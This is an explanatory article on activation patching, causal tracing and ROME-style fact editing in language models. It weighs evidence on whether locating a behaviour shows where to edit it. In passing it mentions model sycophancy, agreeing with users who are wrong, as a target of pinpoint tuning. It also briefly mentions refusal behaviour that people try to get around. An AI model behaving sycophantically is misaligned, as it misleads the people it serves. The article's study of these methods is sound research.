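# What causal localization results do and do not establish about model mechanisms

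## What an activation patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal workings. A researcher runs a model on one input, saves some of the model's intermediate values, inserts them into a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. Researchers also call the method interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis. They mainly use it for localization, which means finding the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

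Researchers disagree about what such a finding establishes. Some have taken a large change in output to show where a model stores a fact, and therefore where to edit the model to change that fact. Others think the experiment supports much less. Judging between these views requires knowing what the experiment does and a little about how language models work.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position.

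Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and each part adds its output to the vector already there. If x stands for the vectors at all positions, one layer does the following, apart from a rescaling of the inputs:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The layers do the processing. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately.

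After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

An activation is a value computed during a run, such as the output of an attention head or MLP layer, or the residual stream at a given layer and position. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights learned in training stay the same across prompts. Patching replaces activations for a single run, whereas editing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights and so can affect every later run.

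### One experiment, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the behaviour under study is the answer "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted prompt, which does not.

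1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations. The model favours "Rome".
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and record the output. The model favours "Paris".
3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart from the Colosseum run. The researcher might choose the output of the tenth MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name. All later layers then compute with the transplanted value.
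4. Compare the output of this patched run with the outputs of the other two.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and plot the results, often as a heatmap.

The two prompts have to line up token by token, or the saved value ends up at the wrong position, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap in names with the same number of tokens. Transplanting a single vector can change the answer. When Lincroft and colleagues took the residual stream at layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it at the last token of "Colosseum", Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered "Paris" instead of "Rome".

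Usually the change is partial, so the researcher needs a scale. A common choice starts from the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The subtraction removes the influence of components that raise the scores of all city names alike. Logits are also steadier units than probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of a token by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it stood before. The patching effect then places the patched run between the other two:

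patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour in full. Values above 1 or below 0 can occur, when a patch overshoots or pushes the answer further towards "Paris". Here is an example with invented numbers, for patches at two different sites:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference | Patching effect |
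|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Patched at site A | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patched at site B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |

The calculation for both sites is (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5/10. But the patch at site A raised the "Rome" logit by 5, while the patch at site B lowered the "Paris" logit by 5 and left "Rome" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower that answer's logit and so improve the logit difference. They advise looking at the individual logits as well. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, apply the same ratio to the logit of the clean answer alone and call the result faithfulness.

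Researchers choose how large an effect must be to count as high. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so that they didn't have to judge plots by eye.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher instead copies activations from the corrupted Louvre run into the clean Colosseum run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain the answer "Rome". On the matching scale for noising, 1 means the behaviour is fully lost.

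Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that noising and denoising can identify different components. (A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.) A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In its first layer, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a single neuron, one unit of an MLP layer, responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", so the neuron still lacks half of its input. Restoring the neuron's own output is sufficient because that value comes from a run in which everything before it was intact.

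When components are redundant, several sites can each be sufficient while none is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealized model. In some cases, patching any one of several components flips the model's decision, but removing any one of them from the weights does not. Calling a component "important" because of a patching result therefore leaves unclear whether the researcher found it to be sufficient or necessary.

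### Why the result depends on the pair of prompts

Nanda (2023), in *How to think about activation patching*, describes a model as a very large number of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Some detect that the text is English, and others detect that a name should come next. Experimenters use well-matched prompts so that nearly all of these circuits behave the same way in both runs. If an activation has the same value in both runs, patching it from one into the other changes nothing. A component can therefore be necessary for the answer "Rome" and still have a patching effect of 0, provided it does the same thing on the Louvre prompt.

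The effect therefore concerns the difference between the two prompts, and changing the corrupted prompt changes what the experiment measures. Wong and colleagues remark that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian counterpart would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. If one prompt were instead about the Colosseum's city and the other about its country, patching would locate what determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

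In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) show that a patching result can depend on the choice of donor prompt. They trained small transformers to output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For example, the answer is 15 when N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0. They then patched the information flowing from the D token to the answer positions. Each source prompt had three donor prompts, all with answers different from its own. When the donor differed only in N, or only in B, the patch changed none of the answers. When it differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time, averaged over three separately trained networks. Someone who had tried only the donors with a different N or B would have concluded that this route did not matter.

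The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark's name with adding random noise to its token vectors, the method used in causal tracing. The effects of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with swapped names. Across their settings, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

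A published effect is normally an average over many prompt pairs of one type, which guards against flukes but does not show that the result holds for other kinds of text. Nanda's example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that supplies the right name after sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The researchers who found it studied it only on sentences of that form, and the same attention heads could be doing something quite different elsewhere. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal, when a model declines harmful requests. If replacing an activation changes how often a model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts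 to get around it.

### Five claims that one high effect may seem to support

Suppose that patching a certain site restores nine tenths of the logit difference on a set of landmark prompts. A reader might take this to support any of five claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. The site holds information relevant to the answer.
2. The model uses that information to produce the answer.
3. The site computes the information, as opposed to receiving it from elsewhere.
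4. Researchers know how the model computes it.
5. The site is the best place to intervene in order to change the behaviour.

Activation patching directly tests whether later layers use the information at a site. If inserting the Colosseum activation turns "Paris" into "Rome", later layers must have responded to something in it. The result therefore also supports the weakest claim, that the site held information distinguishing the two landmarks. But finding information at a site does not show that later layers use it. In Darade and Thorat's networks, a simple linear readout could recover N divided by B to the power D from the vectors at the D token almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect). That quantity depends on all three inputs, yet along the route they tested, the output positions received only D from that token.

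Even the claim that a model uses the patched information needs a control, because inserting any foreign activation is likely to change the output somewhat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had swayed that answer. In the strongest case, a direction in the model's activations predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95, and intervening along it produced the largest effect in the study. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. For patching, Eftekharizadeh proposes comparing the donor of interest with a neutral donor of the same length and attributing only the excess effect to the information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also includes patches of unrelated states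 among the checks that a patching result needs.

A high patching effect does not show that the patched site computes anything. Patching the initial token vectors of the landmark's name turns the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, so the effect is exactly 1. Patching the residual stream at the final position after the last layer also gives an effect of exactly 1, because the model's answer depends only on that vector. Neither site computes that the Colosseum is in Rome, and a site between them with a high effect may compute this fact or may only carry information to or from the components that do. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a module may look critical because it aggregates or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even when its own weights do not implement the capability.

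Establishing how the model computes the answer requires still more evidence. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to prompts containing computer code, follows Heimersheim and Nanda in treating a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, but not as a full account of the model's algorithm. Similarly, Darade and Thorat identify which inputs reach the output positions and by which routes, but leave open how the network combines those inputs into a digit.

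The claim about the best place to intervene is different because it compares sites and concerns editing rather than patching. Patching copies an activation from another run, whereas editing requires finding new weights that work across many prompts without disrupting other behaviour. The experiment does not compare edits at the high-effect site with edits elsewhere. A site could also turn out to be the best place to edit even if nobody knows what it computes.

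The dispute is over the last three claims, about computation, understanding and where to intervene. Each needs assumptions that the patching effect cannot establish, and researchers seldom state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name three for patching: that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. They examined 10 interpretability papers, several of them among the best known in the field. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though 6 discussed them in part. A further check of 30 papers found no such section either. The 10 papers were hand-picked, and the coders of the 30 worked from titles and abstracts, so these counts cannot show how common the omission is across the field.

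## The view that locating a behaviour shows where to change it

The best-known case of using patching results to decide where to edit a model is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to know where a language model stores facts, and their project website says this was both to understand large networks and to fix particular errors in them. They used patching to find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights of one of those layers to change the fact. They took the success of the edit as confirmation that they had found the right place.

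### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject's name, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. They then restore one saved activation at a time and measure the result in probabilities:

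indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the noisy run

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the noisy run

They traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly, and drew ten samples of noise for each. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the noisy runs. They report the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The largest average effects were these:

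| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 | 43% |

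Large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt are unsurprising, but the peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject was new. It comes several tokens before the model has to answer, and at that position the MLP layers had about four times the effect of the attention layers. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. The experiment can therefore identify a range of layers, but not a single layer within it.

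Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers help produce the answer. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. They concluded that the lowest-layer vectors restore the answer only because the middle MLP layers process them, and that this processing is finished by the higher layers.

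The overall pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in those models. The pattern varied between individual facts. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", and for some prompts no part of the subject's name stood out. The size of the peak also depends on the noise, as Zhang and Nanda showed by comparing noise with swapped names.

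Meng and colleagues used the averages to propose that middle MLP layers take in a vector identifying the subject and output vectors encoding what the model has learned about it. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If so, an editing method should be able to write a new fact into any one of those layers.

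### ROME, an edit to one matrix

Causal tracing changes activations, but the hypothesis is about what the weights store. Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test the hypothesis.

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first expands the incoming vector, a nonlinear function transforms the result, and the second matrix, W, produces the layer's output. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values, where the key k is W's input and the value v = Wk is its output. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key should identify the Space Needle, and the value should carry what the model has learned about it. To make the model give Paris as the landmark's location, ROME needs a key k∗ for the subject, a new value v∗ that leads to "Paris", and a change to W that makes it map k∗ to v∗.

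ROME obtains the key by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token. Averaging makes the key less dependent on what precedes the name. Without the random texts, the overall editing score in GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME finds the value by optimization, without changing the weights. It searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing the model describes it as.

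The remaining task is to change W so that k∗ produces v∗ while all other keys produce nearly the same values as before. If K is a matrix whose columns are the keys already in the store and V holds their values, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that minimizes the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗. Assuming that W was the best fit to the old keys and values, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗) and C = KKᵀ.

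The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, so it stays the same when that number is 0.

The matrix C, the uncentred covariance of the keys, records which directions the stored keys commonly use. Using its inverse reduces the edit's effect along those directions. As an invented example, suppose that keys have two components, the first large in ordinary text and the second usually small, and that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The subject's key is (1, 1). After the edit, the key (1, 0) receives about 1% of the change made to the subject's value, and the key (0, 1) receives about 99%. Without C, each would receive half. The edit therefore relies mainly on the components of the subject's key that are rare in other keys. The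 full set of keys that a trained layer stores is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors computed on Wikipedia text.

### Where the edits worked

A model edited to say "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may have learned only that sentence. To distinguish knowing a fact from saying it, Meng and colleagues test whether the edit generalizes to other wordings and whether it is specific. For example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. For these tests they built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects.

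They then applied ROME at different layers and token positions of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where both generalization and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effects found with causal tracing. Edits that took their key from earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, changed outputs about other subjects, or both. The main evidence for their case is that the sites identified with causal tracing were, on average, the best ones for ROME.

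Meng and colleagues fixed ROME at layer 18 and compared it with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact records. An edit counts as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, scored separately on the original prompt and on paraphrases of it. For neighbouring subjects, the old object should remain more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three success rates.

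| Editor | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one MLP layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a network trained to propose edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning could install nearly every false statement, but it either damaged facts about similar subjects or failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on all three measures and led by a similar margin in GPT-J. In a smaller comparison, 15 volunteers judged text from ROME against text from the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

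Meng and colleagues also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the peak for attention. The edited model repeated that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome but did not apply this to paraphrases and related questions. They took this as evidence that MLP layers recall the fact and later attention layers help put it into words.

That comparison is weaker evidence than the sweep across layers and tokens, because it changed the editing method along with the site. The attention edit used fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change, and the same method also did badly on paraphrases when applied to an MLP layer. Meng and colleagues also searched for the best single MLP layer to fine-tune in GPT-2 XL, and chose layer 1 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 for the limited version. The traced layers therefore matched the good layers to edit for ROME but not for fine-tuning.

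A successful edit does not change everything that follows from the edited fact. Meng and colleagues found that edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update models.

### The argument in general form

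The reasoning, which applies beyond facts and ROME, starts from the difference between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use interpretability to improve models, therefore rates the causal support from interventions as strong and that from probes (small classifiers that read information from activations) as weak. It recommends using methods that need less compute to generate hypotheses and causal methods to test them.

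Knowing where a behaviour is located also narrows the search for where to change it. This matters little for single facts, because a ROME edit takes about two seconds and a researcher can try every layer. It matters more when each attempt is a long training run. Confining a change to a small part of the model should also leave most other abilities alone, provided that the part is the right one. ROME, for example, edits a matrix that holds about 10 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights.

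The edit also tests the location. If the middle MLP layers played no part in storing facts, a small change there might have made the model merely repeat one sentence, or say that every landmark in Paris was in Rome. If the tracing were right, one would expect edits to succeed at the predicted site and do worse at other sites. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, list more than a dozen earlier works that validated a location by intervening there. In one of these, Dai and colleagues (2022) turned individual "knowledge neurons" up or down to see whether the model became more or less likely to state a fact. Hase and colleagues call the assumption behind this practice reasonable, but they found that tracing results for individual facts do not predict where edits succeed.

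A successful edit at the located site shows that the change can be made there. To show that the site is the best place for it, researchers must also make comparable edits elsewhere, as Meng and colleagues did with ROME. The strength of this evidence depends on which alternatives they try.

### From single facts to post-training

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues soon followed it with MEMIT, which spreads changes over several MLP layers and can insert thousands of facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied both steps to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

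By 2026 researchers were using the same two steps in many kinds of post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which criticises the approach, calls it "locate-then-update" and describes it as predominant. As the paper describes it, researchers first identify the components critical to a task, then train only those components and freeze the rest. The paper cites uses in knowledge editing, reinforcement learning and unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or abilities from a model.

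Zhang and colleagues catalogue more than 200 papers on locating parts of models and intervening on them. They express the version that changes weights as

θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ,

where θ stands for the original weights, Δθ for the proposed changes, and M for a mask that is 1 where a weight may change and 0 where it may not. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.) Training then minimizes the error on the new behaviour plus a penalty for disturbing old ones. Localization supplies the mask. Their examples include:

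| Aim | Parts that researchers located and trained | How they located them |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce gender bias | Certain attention heads in late layers | Interventions |
| Improve arithmetic | Attention heads and MLP layers critical to calculation | Interventions |
| Improve safety | A small set of "safety neurons", mostly in early attention layers | Size of activations |
| Improve translation | Neurons relevant to a pair of languages | Gradients |

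Another method, Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It trains only the roughly 4% of attention heads that contribute most to the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that it preserved general reasoning better than standard instruction tuning. That comparison shows a benefit from training fewer heads, but it does not show that these heads were better targets than an equal number chosen at random.

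The table also shows that part of the justification for this practice doesn't apply to every project. The claim that interventions separate causes from correlates supports the projects that located components by intervening. It doesn't support choosing components by the size of their activations, which Zhang and colleagues themselves class as a correlational method. They also describe gradients as only a local approximation of a causal test.

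Some newer editing methods keep the principle but choose the location differently. In *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yan and colleagues criticize earlier methods for fixing the layers in advance, and instead select the weights separately for each edit. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compare the internals of models after successful and failed edits, and use the differences to decide where to steer activations.

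Zhang and colleagues rate targeted training as having strong effects and few side effects if the localization is accurate. They warn that if researchers train the wrong components, the intended change may fall short, move to other parts of the model or cause brittle side effects. A failed update alone is therefore weak evidence against the view that locating a behaviour shows where to change it, because defenders of the view can always say the location was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of whether a located component belongs to the mechanism. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the location before the update and compare the result with that of the same update made elsewhere.

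## The view that tracing and editing answer different questions

Meng and colleagues compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there. These averages can match even if, for a particular fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect is no better to edit than any other. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two fact by fact, and found almost no relationship between tracing effect and edit success. In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and which weights to edit is a different question.

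Earlier results showed that ROME and MEMIT work well when they edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. But for many facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, the tracing effect peaks in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit had to be made where the model stores the fact, edits to those facts should have failed.

### The test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. They used ROME to install a false answer for each fact, such as "Sweden" for the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J.

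Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the increase in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) / (1 − P before the edit)

For example, if an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. They scaled tracing effects from 0 to 1, like other patching effects. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token.

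At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. The correlation should have been positive if edits worked best where tracing located the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero.

They fitted three linear regressions to compare the influence of tracing with that of the choice of layer. Each data point was one fact edited at one layer, and R² is the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a regression accounts for.

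| Information used | Predicted score for an edit | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Layer only | The average score at that layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect only | A point on one straight line for all layers | 0.016 |
| Both | A point on a separate line for each layer | 0.948 |

Once we know how well edits work on average at a layer, knowing how strongly a particular fact traced to that layer hardly improves the prediction of edit success. It raises the share of variance explained from 0.947 to 0.948. These regressions don't rule out that tracing averaged over many facts points to good layers for editing, because the layer term would already account for any such agreement.

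### Making the edit more like tracing

Tracing restores the true answer to a noisy prompt, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to an intact one. Hase and colleagues devised four more editing problems to test whether tracing would predict editing success better if the edit resembled tracing more closely. The last column below gives the most variance in success that tracing explained beyond what the layer explained, across four editing methods.

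| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Intact | Raise the probability of a false answer ("Sweden") | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Raise the probability of the model's answer to the noisy prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Lower the probability of the true answer ("Spain") | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Raise the probability of the true answer | 1.1 |
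| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Raise the probability of the true answer | 3.2 |

The four methods were ROME, MEMIT, and two versions of fine-tuning that limited each weight's change, one applied to a single layer and the other to five. MEMIT and five-layer fine-tuning could edit exactly the five layers that tracing had restored, but this made little difference. Tracing also helped little with erasing or amplifying a fact, although the fact's location in the model might be expected to matter most for those tasks. Across all 20 combinations of problem and method, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average.

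The gain of 3.2 points came from fine-tuning five layers for fact forcing, where R² rose from 0.634 to 0.666. Fact forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to recognise a subject through random noise, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noisy input, because the other problems varied the target answer and the direction of the change without producing a similar gain. Their explanation fits the general point that a patching effect is specific to a particular pair of prompts. Even for fact forcing, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the tracing results.

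### Why an edit can work at other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information about a subject that the model has gathered across five or ten other layers, whether earlier or later. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then show which layers the model uses to store a fact, while editing would show which ones it could use.

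They also give a reason to doubt this, though they leave the question open. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which suggests that each layer depends on receiving the right information from earlier layers. If so, the point at which a fact enters the residual stream should matter.

A later case study supports the idea of overriding. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". They converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the next token to see at which layer an answer emerged. In the original model, a token related to South Africa first reached the top ten at layer 39 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer would probably have emerged at about the same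 depth as the old one. Tracing would have selected layer 7, and Benz and colleagues report similar results from editing there. However, the study tested only one fact, and it shows that the new answer takes a different course through the model but not how it displaces the old one.

The results on layers do not undermine the evidence that ROME works best on average when applied at the last token of the subject, as tracing had suggested. Hase and colleagues count this among the things learned from tracing, though they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

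If tracing and editing answer different questions, whether an edit succeeds or fails is not evidence about whether tracing found where the model stores the fact. On this view, ROME's success in the middle layers is weaker confirmation of the tracing results than Meng and colleagues took it to be.

### How far a ceiling explains the result

ROME's average rewrite score in this experiment was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation in edit success for tracing to predict.

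An idealized calculation shows how much a ceiling on edit success could lower the correlation. Suppose that 1 edit in 100 fails completely, the rest succeed completely, and tracing effects follow a normal distribution. Even if the failures are exactly the facts with the smallest tracing effects, the correlation is only about 0.27. With 4 failures in 100, it is about 0.44. The layer 6 result should therefore be compared with a figure of this size, not with 1. A ceiling can weaken a positive correlation, but it wouldn't normally make it negative.

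The ceiling also affects the figure of 94.7% for the choice of layer. A ROME edit depends on later attention layers to carry the change to the end of the prompt. No attention layers follow the last MLP layer, so an edit there can barely affect the answer. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply an average score close to zero at layer 28. Most of the 94.7% therefore reflects the difference between one layer where ROME cannot work and others where it nearly always does. The figure is of little use for choosing among the layers that work.

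Other measures of success leave more room for a relationship. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if the edit leaves the new answer's probability unchanged for similar subjects, such as Marseille when the edit concerns Paris, and 0 if it changes it as much as possible. For error injection with ROME, the regressions gave these results:

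| Measure of success | R² from layer only | R² from layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase score | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.629 |

The edit layer leaves 72% of the variance in paraphrase scores unexplained, and tracing effects explain about a thirtieth of that remainder. Edits at the same layer also differ more on the average of the three scores than on the rewrite score. Predictions based only on the layer have a typical error of 0.13 for the average, compared with 0.07 for the rewrite score. So there were differences between facts that tracing could have predicted. At most layers, facts with larger tracing effects had somewhat lower average scores, which is the opposite of what the storage hypothesis predicts.

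Hase and colleagues obtained similar results in several other checks:

- In GPT-2 XL, they edited 14 layers, and tracing added at most about 2 percentage points, again for fact forcing.
- On ZSRE, a dataset of factual questions, the layer alone explained 79.5% of the variance in rewrite scores and the tracing effect alone 4.2%. Edits within a layer varied more than on CounterFact, but their success was still nearly unrelated to tracing.
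- They located facts a different way, by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much of the answer's probability disappeared. The correlations with edit success were again near zero.
- They looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts were so spread out that every edit hit part of them. Adding tracing raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.
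- They used only the effect at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its change, and found no positive correlation at any layer.

The ceiling therefore weakens the result for ROME's rewrite score but does not explain the whole pattern. Tracing a single fact may also be too unreliable to predict anything well. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings. For the Space Needle, three wordings gave layers 18, 14 and 14. These are a few chosen examples, but a measurement that shifts this much would correlate weakly with edit success even if the model stored each fact in a definite place. Under either explanation, tracing is of little help in choosing which layer to edit.

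The experiments cover short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues warn against extending the conclusion to other kinds of knowledge, larger models or other methods. They think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

### Later evidence on choosing layers

Choosing a separate layer for every fact may not be worthwhile anyway. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of three models with R-ROME, a variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The table shows the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly with each of these choices and with the layer that causal tracing selected.

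| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer selected by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZSRE | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.967 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
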